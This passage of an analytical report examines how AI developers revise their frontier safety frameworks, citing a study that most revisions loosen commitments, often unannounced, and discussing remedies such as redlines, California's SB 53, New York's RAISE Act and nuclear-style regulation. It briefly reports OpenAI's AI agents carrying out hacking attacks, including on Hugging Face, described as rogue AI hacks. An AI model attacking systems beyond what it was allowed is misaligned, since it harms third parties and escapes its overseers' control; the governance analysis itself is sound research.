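Three of these changes replaced a standard that outsiders could check with one that only the developer can judge. Google DeepMind dropped a figure and a range of years, Meta dropped a flat prohibition, and xAI dropped a test score. Meta's and xAI's new rules are better thought out in some ways, and all three companies' rules might be as strict in practice as the old ones, but readers have to rely on the companies to tell them whether they are.

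Astra was a different case, because OpenAI left the threshold unchanged and admitted that its model had crossed it. The flexibility was in the consequence of crossing it. Since April 2025, the framework had required OpenAI to halt, but OpenAI could end that requirement by specifying its own safeguards. Anyone watching only for new versions of the framework would have seen no change in August 2026.

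## Do revisions mostly loosen commitments, and does that show drift?

When developers change an existing commitment, they loosen it about three times out of four. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute reached this figure in *Silent Revision*, the first study to trace individual commitments through successive versions of the frameworks. The figure is weaker evidence of drift than it sounds, because a developer that learned from experience perfectly rationally could also loosen its limits most of the time.

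### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the developers published for their revisions, such as changelogs or blog posts. Seven developers had published more than one version. From these, Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and looked for each earlier commitment's counterpart in the later version.

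Zhu counted any statement that the developer will follow a practice as a commitment, even if the text says only that it "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firm the promise is, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result. Zhu classified each commitment as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, or moved to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Commitments that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as weaker, and new commitments went into a separate category.

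Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's explanation would learn about each change. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader learns that the timing changed but not that the discussions may be half as frequent. Zhu calls this a partial announcement, which counts as silent only on a strict reading.

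Other changes were silent under both readings. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause or delay whenever it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. Under the second, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

### Three in four changes loosened a commitment

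Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The table counts all three as loosening. The table's last two columns show the share of material changes, including additions, that the developer's explanation did not identify.

| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Share loosened | Commitments added | Not identified, strict | Not identified, lenient |
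|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 82% | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 93% | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 32 | 94% | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 74% | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 38% | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 46% | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 13 | 69% | 8 | 86% | 62% |
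| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 15 | 73% | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, draft of 10 February to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 100% | 0 | No explanation | No explanation |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 27 | 63% | 7 | No explanation | No explanation |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 4 | 25% | 5 | No explanation | No explanation |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 34 | 71% | 10 | No explanation | No explanation |

In nine of the twelve revisions, most of the changes loosened commitments. This result does not depend on any single developer, since the share of such revisions stays between 67 and 78 per cent when each company is left out in turn.

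The 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a tightening, only 48 per cent of all material changes would be loosenings. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, developers added 151 commitments and removed or relocated 39. Of the commitments they kept but altered, 148 became weaker and 54 became stronger. Whether the frameworks became looser overall depends on how much each commitment matters, which a count can't show because a commitment to publish a report and a commitment to pause development each count as one.

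### Developers often leave readers to find the changes

Across those eight revisions, developers' explanations left out 64 per cent of material changes on the strict reading and 30 per cent on the lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, which explained nothing; counting its 88 changes as unidentified would raise them to 71 and 43 per cent. They also exclude the revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, which shows every change in the text but not which ones matter.

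Long explanations didn't necessarily cover all the changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, but on the strict reading it left 58 of the 86 material changes unidentified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues, cites the same revision as a good example because Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Both assessments can be right, since a company can explain its reasons well without listing everything it changed.

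Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, and xAI and Google DeepMind lost points on some of them after revisions in 2025. For example, xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain situations, but after the revision said only that it "may notify" them. The researchers point out that a company can simplify its public promises while improving what it does internally. But without a list of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

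Developers also seem less open about loosening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, which requires an explanation to make clear what happened to the commitment, they failed to identify 70 per cent of loosenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which requires only a mention of the commitment's subject, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance.

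Zhu thinks this pattern fits organisations that show outsiders a more impressive set of rules than they follow. Vaughan's structural secrecy would explain why some changes go unmentioned, but not why loosenings go unmentioned more often. An innocent explanation is that the people who write changelogs are proud of the new measures and describe those first. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and the evidence is too thin to support one, since OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings for comparison and three others contained four each.

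### How reliable are the figures?

A Claude model first coded the changes, Zhu reviewed the doubtful cases, and several Claude models then repeated parts of the work. No other person coded the changes independently, and the study relied partly on Anthropic's models to assess Anthropic and its competitors. The models' codes matched Zhu's closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but much less closely on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partially.

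Rechecking cut the lenient rate of silent changes from 53 to 30 per cent, so another coder might well get a different figure. The strict rate and the share of loosenings are more reliable, since the first fell only from 67 to 64 per cent and the second from 77 to 75. The share of loosenings depends more on Zhu's rule for mixed changes. Leaving out the 54 changes that went both ways would lower it to 70 per cent, and counting them all as strengthenings would lower it to about 58. Nobody has done a similar count for other industries' safety standards, so it is unclear whether 75 per cent is unusual.

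### Does honest learning go both ways equally often?

A developer that loosens its limits three times as often as it tightens them is not necessarily biased. The argument that it must be assumes an unbiased developer would do both about equally often, which is incorrect, though it resembles a correct principle.

The correct principle is that a rational person can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction on average. If Larch expects next month's evidence to lower its estimate of a risk, it should lower the estimate now. Writing p for the estimate,

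expected value of p next month, given what Larch knows today = p today.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this property in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to test whether people change their minds rationally, even without knowing what evidence those people saw.

The principle limits the average change, not the number of rises and falls. Suppose Larch thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. It has a test that finds the ability half the time if it exists and never gives a false alarm. There is a 5 per cent chance that the test finds something, in which case Larch's estimate jumps to 100 per cent. Otherwise the estimate falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. The average is

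0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 5.3% ≈ 10%,

exactly where Larch started. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the general rule, that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction balances a large chance of weak evidence in the other. If 20 developers were in Larch's position, about 19 would lower their estimates, and all 19 would be right to do so.

The same thing can happen in small steps. Suppose the test has five parts, which look for the ability in five different forms, and each part would catch a different tenth of the models that have it. As Larch gets one clean result after another, its estimate falls from 10 per cent to 9.1, 8.2, 7.2, 6.3 and finally 5.3. There is a 95 per cent chance that an outsider will see five reductions in a row. If the outsider assumed that rises and falls were equally likely, they would put the chance at 1 in 32 and wrongly accuse Larch of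 bias.

Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example, in which a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises his chance of winning, so a rational observer's estimate rises gradually until he wins or makes one. They show that a single series of very small changes in someone's estimate is not enough to reject the hypothesis that the person is rational.

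### What would reveal a biased estimate?

In Larch's case, a sign of bias would be that the rare large increases never happen. Among 100 independent developers in the same position, about five should find the dangerous ability. The chance that none would find it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so if none did, something would probably be wrong. But with 20 developers that chance is 36 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only with 59 or more.

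Real developers aren't independent either. They read the same research, hire from the same pool and copy one another's frameworks. If they all overestimated a danger in 2023, they may all correct the mistake in 2026. So the 306 changes from seven companies could reflect a much smaller number of lessons.

A better test would group cases using only what the developer knew beforehand and check the average change in each group, which should be zero. Larch could record its estimate for every model before testing begins and compare it with the final one. If the estimates fell on average for models with a planned release date but not for research prototypes, Larch would have good evidence that commercial pressure was distorting its judgement. Outsiders usually can't run this test because developers mostly publish only their final estimates.

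Larch could still pass that test while avoiding bad news. Augenblick and Rabin note that a person who completely ignores a piece of evidence can still satisfy the rule. If Larch looks at unfavourable results and throws them out, its estimates will tend to fall. But if it never runs a test that might find the ability, its estimate won't move, and nothing will look wrong.

A change that surprises the developer may still be predictable to somebody else. *Information Validates the Prior* shows that, under certain conditions, a person with a different starting belief expects new information to move your estimate towards theirs. A critic who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Larch's model is dangerous expects the test to find the ability 15 per cent of the time, and Larch's estimate to rise to 19.5 per cent on average. An optimist who puts the chance at 2 per cent expects Larch's estimate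 to fall to about 6.2 per cent on average. If the optimist turns out to be right, this may show that they knew more than Larch, but it doesn't show that Larch reasoned badly.

Ordinary forecasters don't fully meet this standard of rationality. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20 per cent more movement than the rule allows. People who make this error change their minds too much, but not necessarily towards one outcome. People can also move predictably towards alarm. In 2023, Carlsmith described people who became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out. If they had already expected the better model, they should have been worried before it arrived.

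### Some thresholds should loosen

A threshold is a choice as well as a belief, and people can rationally plan to change their choices. A driver in fog plans to speed up when the fog clears. Similarly, a developer that sets a strict threshold because it knows very little should expect to relax it as it learns more.

Suppose Larch doesn't know how large a gap between the groups in its novice trial would indicate real danger. Its best guess is 14 points, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 3. Larch will accept only a 5 per cent chance that danger begins below its threshold, so it sets the threshold at

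14 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 9.1 points.

It then does research that halves the standard deviation to 1.5. The research might raise or lower the best guess, but on average it stays at 14, and the threshold becomes

14 − 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ 11.5 points.

If the research could surprise Larch in either direction, Larch would raise its threshold about 83 per cent of the time. An outsider would usually see it loosen its limit, even though it would be accepting exactly the same risk as before and its beliefs would follow the martingale rule.

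These numbers are invented, but they show that a developer could be learning carefully even if a large majority of its revisions loosen commitments. This defence works only if the developer began with a margin for its ignorance and that ignorance has since shrunk. Anthropic gave nearly the opposite reason for dropping its sixfold buffer, saying it could not measure the buffer with confidence. Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" doesn't follow from better measurement either.

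Many other changes have little to do with how dangerous a model is. If Larch drops a promise because a competitor won't make the same one, it has learned something about the competitor. That may give Larch good reasons to accept more risk, but the martingale rule can't determine whether it should, because the rule applies to Larch's beliefs and not to how much danger it will tolerate.

### The case that loosening is learning

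Karnofsky defends Anthropic's version 3.0 mostly by arguing that the earlier promises were badly designed. He helped develop the idea of these frameworks with METR in 2023 and says he always regarded the first one as a draft. He thinks he and others set its goals by asking what would make the risk low, and paid too little attention to whether a company could achieve them. He expected companies to object to unrealistic goals and to revise them easily later, but many people came to see the policy as permanently binding, and changing it took about a year of effort.

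Karnofsky compares two of Anthropic's goals. Making its models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons was difficult but possible, and the policy got many teams to work on it. Protecting the weights of future models against a hostile state was so far out of reach that the goal gave staff little useful direction. They could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was a long way off. Karnofsky thinks an impossible goal can make safety work worse, because people start trying to satisfy the wording of a rule they consider unreasonable. He wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a company has done something wrong by loosening a promise.

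GovAI also defends the revision, because it would rather a company be honest about its limits than make a promise it won't keep. It adds that no current framework is likely to remain suitable for long, so the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early. But its approval depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

Part of this defence is convincing. If a company finds it can't keep a promise, saying so early gives everyone else time to react. Karnofsky also cites real evidence from after 2023, such as Anthropic's experience trying to meet its own security standard.

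But some of what he describes was foreseeable. He says he already doubted in 2023 that any company could protect its weights against hostile states if AI developed very quickly. He supported the goal anyway, expecting people to work something out later. If the people who design a limit expect to relax it when it starts to matter, relaxing it isn't learning in the sense of the martingale rule, because the original limit never reflected what they thought the company would do.

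### What the critics reply

Few critics want Anthropic to keep a bad promise simply because it made it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. But he argues that because people had relied on the promise, Anthropic should lose trust even if it was right to change course. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for abandoning it.

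Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the company's models from state-backed hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that staff also used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. If so, Anthropic kept benefits it had gained from the stronger promise after it adopted a weaker one.

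Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes much of this. He agrees that staff, including himself, made the early commitments sound far firmer than they should have, though he disputes some details and thinks version 3.0 is a better policy. His admission suggests both that Anthropic has learned something about making promises and that readers who took the first version at face value overestimated how much it would restrain the company.

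Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, asks people to change their expectations and "not always be surprised in the same direction". This is an informal version of the martingale rule, and it applies better to readers' beliefs than to companies' thresholds. A reader's belief that a company will keep a promise when it becomes expensive is a prediction that will turn out true or false. If one company after another disappoints that reader, the reader should start with less trust next time.

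Yudkowsky also said that, as far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something expensive for safety in the future had backed out when the time came. That claim now looks too strong, since OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. But neither company stopped developing its best models for long, so these cases don't show that a developer would keep a promise if doing so meant losing its lead.

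Chris Painter of METR welcomed Anthropic's plans to publish more about risk, but worried that replacing fixed thresholds with general assessments could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. This concern applies even if Anthropic's reasons for the change were good, because a company could learn something true from each revision and still lose the point at which it had agreed to stop and reconsider.

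### How learning and drift would look different

One sign that a loosened limit reflects learning rather than drift is that the developer can name evidence that arrived after it set the old limit and could have led it to tighten the limit instead. A laboratory trial qualifies, because it could have shown that a model was more dangerous than expected. Competitive pressure is weaker evidence of learning, because the developer already knew it had competitors when it set the old limit.

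It also matters whether a revision goes further than the lesson behind it supports, as it did when Anthropic removed its lower threshold for AI research along with promises it could not keep alone. A sound reason justifies only the changes that depend on it, not unrelated loosening in the same revision.

Honest learning can consist of many small reductions and a few large increases, so the large increases deserve more attention than the overall count. Examples include OpenAI rating Astra as Critical after checking its first result for errors, and Anthropic declaring in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold. These were changes in the companies' estimates, and it is harder to find a case where a developer greatly tightened a threshold, or the consequence of crossing one, when this would hold back its own next model.

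Agreement between people with different interests is also informative. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models, so he has no obvious reason to excuse the company, yet he agrees that its old policy was unworkable. This makes it more likely that the policy was badly designed. There is no similar agreement about many of the smaller changes, partly because so few people know about them.

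The strongest evidence will be whether developers keep their replacement promises. Developers that loosened their early commitments because those were unrealistic should be able to keep more realistic ones, while developers that loosened them because they had become inconvenient will probably loosen the new ones for the same reason. Anthropic has met some of the safety goals it set in February 2026, but these burden it much less than a delay would. It also narrowed its research threshold less than five months after introducing it, and its promises to delay depend on that threshold.

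thezvi has said publicly that he will admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead may one day provide the test. If the promise ever applies and the company waits, it will be good evidence that the earlier revisions were learning. If it rewrites the promise first, the case for drift will be much stronger.

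## What makes a threshold harder to loosen unnoticed?

Larch had six ways to get a model past its limit without changing the model. A published list of changes to its framework would expose some of them, but others don't require changing the framework. The table compares that remedy with two more: reporting each model's result against both the original and current thresholds, and giving an outsider the power to approve the limit or make the estimate.

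| What Larch changes | List of changes | Result against the original threshold | Outsider with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Shows the new wording | Shows whether the new wording altered the result | Can refuse the new wording |
| Test | Shows it if the framework names the test | Shows the effect if Larch still runs the old test | Can choose the test |
| Safety margin | Shows it if the framework states the margin | Shows the effect if Larch keeps the old margin | Can insist on a margin |
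| Estimate | Shows nothing | Shows nothing, because both results use the same estimate | Can make its own estimate |
| Consequence | Shows the new wording | Shows nothing unless Larch also reports what it first promised to do | Can refuse the new wording |
| Baseline | Shows it if the framework states the baseline | Shows the effect if Larch keeps the old comparison group | Can choose the comparison group |

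### Listing every change

The easiest remedy is a redline, which software can produce in seconds. *Silent Revision* includes a small test of how well one works. Zhu traced all 61 commitments in Anthropic's version 3.0 through to version 3.1 and found five material changes. Anthropic's redline marked all five, while the changelog and version history published with it left two unidentified on the strict reading. But a redline marks a corrected comma and a weakened promise in the same way, and for two of the five changes this one did not show the direction of the change. A redline also helps much less when a company rewrites most of a document, because then nearly everything is marked.

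Zhu proposes that regulators require developers to list every material change, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Among the eight revisions that came with an explanation, explanations with more separate items tended to omit a smaller share of the changes (a rank correlation of −0.58). The correlation with the explanation's length was weaker (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to prove much. Zhu would also accept a redline, which seems lenient because a redline reveals little about the direction of a change.

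California and the European Union already have rules on revisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, requires a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. Signatories must also send each update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, within five business days.

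Neither rule requires a developer to identify each change. Suppose that in one revision Larch raises its threshold from ten points to twelve and stops commissioning outside tests. It publishes the new text with a note that the framework now reflects two years' experience of running trials with novices. The note is true and justifies the revision, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the outside tests had stopped. Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 had similar gaps. Zhu found that it never said Anthropic had removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The EU's rule comes closer to requiring developers to identify each change, because a changelog has to state how the framework changed, but a developer might satisfy it by writing that some requirements are now "less prescriptive".

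So far there is no sign that the Californian duty has made revisions easier to follow. On Zhu's strict reading, developers failed to identify 60 per cent of material changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. The samples are too small to show that disclosure got worse.

The thirty days allowed for publishing a change are also a weakness. As the law is worded, Larch could apparently raise its threshold on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new threshold on 31 March. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model, which might reveal the change. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires new text to be public by the day it takes effect.

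It is also unclear which documents these duties cover. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describe OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as the document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are in its separate Preparedness Framework. If the law covers only the first document, OpenAI could rewrite its definition of Critical without having to justify the change under SB 53. A court might well reject that reading, since OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach".

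Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, whose changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Requiring developers to list their changes would therefore work better if they also had to keep every old version online.

### Has anyone enforced these laws?

No case under SB 53 itself appears to have become public by early December 2026, though a watchdog group, the Midas Project, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times. Fortune (2026) reported the group's first allegation in February, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In September the group alleged at least three violations that year. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to Nolan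 and Forlini, OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers a mistake. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If he wins on those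 points, states may be able to use much older laws to hold developers to their safety promises.

These disputes are all about whether OpenAI kept its current promises. None involves a developer loosening a promise first and then complying with the looser version. SB 53 allows this as long as the developer publishes the new text and a justification.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thirty-day duty almost word for word, and so has the same gap. But the act also creates an office that can write further rules on what developers publish, and that office could probably require a list of changes without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the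 act also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The fines are small for the companies these laws cover. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company at that minimum takes in $3 million in a little over two days, so bad publicity or the risk of a bigger lawsuit probably matters more to it than the fine.

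### Keeping the original threshold in view

A list of changes shows that a threshold has moved, but readers still have to work out whether the move made any difference. A developer could show this by reporting each model's result against both the original threshold and the current one. This would extend OpenAI and Anthropic's existing practice of measuring a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021 or 2023.

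Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons shows how such a report might work. A model used to meet the threshold if it provided significant help. Under the May 2026 wording, it must replace a scarce specialist, but the threshold also covers less destructive weapons. The four models in the table are invented.

| What the model does | Most destructive weapon it helps with | Old wording | New wording | Either wording |
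|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up a team that has a specialist | Far worse than COVID-19 | Reached | Not reached | Reached |
| Replaces the specialist | About as bad as COVID-19 | Not reached | Reached | Reached |
| Replaces the specialist | Far worse than COVID-19 | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Speeds up a team that has a specialist | About as bad as COVID-19 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

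Each wording puts two of the four models above the threshold, but not the same two. If a developer reported only the result under the new wording, readers would see that the first model was below the threshold but could not know that it had been above it a month earlier.

The last column suggests a rule for the period just after a revision. A developer could delay a loosened threshold until after the model that prompted the change, and meanwhile treat a model as past the threshold if it meets either wording. Stricter parts of the revision would then apply at once, and only the looser parts would wait. Anthropic's new wording took effect two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so under this rule it would have judged both models by both wordings. The delay would probably have made little difference to Anthropic for Mythos 5, which reportedly got the protections for novel weapons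 anyway, and readers would have learned whether either model had crossed the old threshold.

A fixed delay is a more rigid version of thezvi's higher standard for relaxing a rule while a decision is pending. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution applies one to a comparable conflict of interest. A law that changes the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next House election. Members can still vote for a pay rise, but some of them may have lost their seats by the time it takes effect.

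A developer could get around a delay that lasts only until its next model is released. Larch could loosen its threshold, release a small model that worries nobody, and then apply the looser threshold to the large model it had planned all along. A fixed delay of, say, six months would be harder to exploit, as would a rule that the old threshold applies to every model already in training. Larch could also waive the delay. In one experiment, experienced managers did not withdraw failing products despite having written their own rule for doing so, so the delay would be safer if it were enforced by someone who does not want the model released.

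People can also reinterpret old wording. "Significantly help" has no number attached, so the staff who apply it in 2027 may do so less strictly than those who wrote it. Larch would need to keep the old test, the old margin and a record of how it decided earlier borderline cases.

A developer also shouldn't keep reporting against an old threshold forever. Once models pass a test easily, the developer will report every time that the newest model has crossed the original threshold, and readers may get used to this, as NASA got used to burnt O-rings. Larch could retire an old threshold after explaining why the danger behind it no longer matters or which current threshold covers it.

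### Letting someone else set the limit

Neither of these remedies will stop a biased estimate. Larch could borrow the American rule for retesting medicines, fix the number of estimates in advance and report them all, but its own staff would still be making the estimates.

Outside reviewers can help, as METR did when it calculated the 1.97 figure for Anthropic's acceleration. But METR depended on Anthropic for the data and could not publish much of it. SB 53 helps somewhat. A developer must describe and justify any redactions in the documents the law requires, as far as secrecy permits, and must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator may eventually read it.

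A New York State Senate bill would require every large developer to hire an outside verifier each year to report on whether it had complied with its framework, where the framework was too vague to judge, and whether its redactions were proper. This should reveal when a developer breaks its promises, but not necessarily when it loosens them. Zhu points out that an auditor who works from the current text alone accepts every earlier unannounced change as the new baseline. Lawmakers could address this by requiring the verifier to compare the framework with earlier versions too.

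Reviewers of this kind can criticize a limit, but without a veto they can't stop the developer from changing it. At Anthropic, the obvious candidate to hold a veto is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic could require the trustees' consent, rather than just consult them, for any amendment that loosens a threshold. This reform would take little effort, although the trustees would still get most of their information from the staff who wanted the change.

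A regulator could go further by setting a minimum. In May 2026, the New York senator Andrew Gounardes introduced another bill, also called *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), under which the new state office would write minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and the office would review them every year. Developers could still revise their thresholds, but not below that minimum. Its effect would depend on whether the office defined "unreasonable" in measurable terms.

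American nuclear power already works roughly like this. A reactor's licence contains safety limits, and an operator that exceeds one must shut the reactor down until the regulator, the NRC, permits a restart. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself when it had done enough to resume the paused work on Astra.

As the rules stood in 2025, a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 let operators make many small changes to a plant without asking. But they needed the NRC's approval for a change that would do any of the following:

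- make an accident more than minimally more frequent
- alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the method of calculation used in the plant's safety analysis.

The last condition matters especially for AI because it stops an operator from keeping the limit while switching to a more convenient way of measuring against it.

These limits do change. When an operator applies to amend its licence, the NRC publishes a notice, and people the change would affect can request a hearing. To change its general rules, the NRC normally publishes a draft, invites comments and explains its final decision. In 1999 it used this process to loosen a rule that had required operators to get approval for any change that might make an accident more likely. The revised rule stopped requiring approval when the increase in likelihood was minimal.

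Regulators also come under pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the model of radiation harm behind its exposure limits, and to finish rewriting its rules within eighteen months. So a limit set by a regulator can still be loosened, but the company that would profit can't loosen it itself, and the regulator has to give its reasons in public.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces this division of labour to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. He did recommend an upper limit for nuclear power, though others had to adopt it. His limit was about one death a year for every 10,000 people, because people already accept roughly that much risk in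 everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now want both to measure the risks and to decide whether to accept them.

AI companies could more easily hand over the decision about acceptable risk than the measurement of it. A legislature can decide how large a chance of catastrophe is too large without access to a model, but estimating that chance requires access, along with skills that few people outside the companies have. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, describes the law as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government the power to check their claims. AI developers also work at a faster pace than reactor operators. A reactor runs for decades, so its operator can wait for a licence amendment, whereas a developer may release several models in the time a hearing takes.

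### What stricter rules could cost

A threshold that is hard to change will sometimes preserve a mistake. Anthropic later judged its 2023 threshold for self-copying models too strict, but if a regulator had written it into law, the company might still be following it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but also that waiting can leave society exposed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

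Zhu also worries that developers could meet a duty to list changes, but defeat its purpose, by publishing redlines that mark every edit without showing which ones matter. More subtly, they could avoid the duty by moving details out of the framework. Larch could move its ten-point figure to an internal testing manual, list that as one change, and then alter the figure repeatedly without listing anything. To prevent this, the duty would have to cover every document used to decide whether a model passes.

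The most serious drawback is that developers may promise less. SB 53 requires them to describe how they set thresholds and to comply with whatever they write, but it doesn't require them to adopt any particular threshold. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." If OpenAI had never promised to publish risk tiers, the Midas Project could not have accused it of leaving them out, which gives developers a reason to avoid such promises.

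There is little evidence that developers are already weakening their commitments to avoid liability. In Zhu's data, loosenings made up 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 72 per cent in those completed afterwards. xAI did replace its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general rule in June 2026, five months after the law took effect, but it gave no reason. Minimum standards would reduce the temptation to weaken commitments, because a developer could no longer avoid liability by promising almost nothing.

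A rule that slows down only loosening could have a similar effect, since a developer would hesitate to tighten a threshold that it might struggle to loosen again. One option is to let developers label a new threshold as provisional for a fixed period, perhaps a year, during which they could withdraw the threshold with a public explanation. They would have to apply the label when they announced the threshold. Otherwise, after a model scored eleven, Larch could claim that its ten-point limit had been provisional all along.
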